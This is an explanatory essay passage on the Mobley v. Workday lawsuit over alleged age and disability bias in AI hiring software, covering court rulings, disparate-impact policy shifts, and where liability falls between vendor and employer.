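The lawsuit against Workday is the main American test of whether a vendor can be liable for its hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software. On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought the central issue, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, could be addressed with evidence common to the group, even if employers relied on the system to different degrees.

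Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The Justice Department went further in its legal opinion of 9 June 2026 against the Uniform Guidelines. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and it cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. It also concerns Title VII, while Mobley's age and disability claims rest on other statutes.

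Lin has since made two more rulings in the case. On 22 June, she allowed claims under California's employment law, holding that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers were also liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). On 6 July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her earlier decision that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). That earlier decision is vulnerable because two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive).

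None of these rulings is a finding that Workday discriminated. In filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

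Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. If that is right, people who have spent nearly four years suing over age still have no selection rates by age. Their own lawyers caused part of the delay. According to an order published by Justia, they asked for bias-testing material but never filed the arguments the magistrate judge had requested. Lawsuits can force a company to act, but they are a slow and uneven way to find out what its software does.

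Vendor liability does not relieve employers of their own. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, says that the hiring firm bears the legal exposure, and advises employers to make vendors report selection rates for each position and group. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that employers in the state remain responsible for decisions made with AI. The retailer should ask for those selection rates before it signs, because Workday's customers are now finding it hard to settle who holds the data.

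The law would do little for the applicants the retailer is most likely to flag wrongly. Federal age discrimination law protects only workers aged 40 and over, so a 22-year-old applicant has no claim under it, although New York and some other states also protect younger adults. If the retailer equalised its false positive rates by flagging more older applicants, some of those it newly rejected would be over 40 and could sue.
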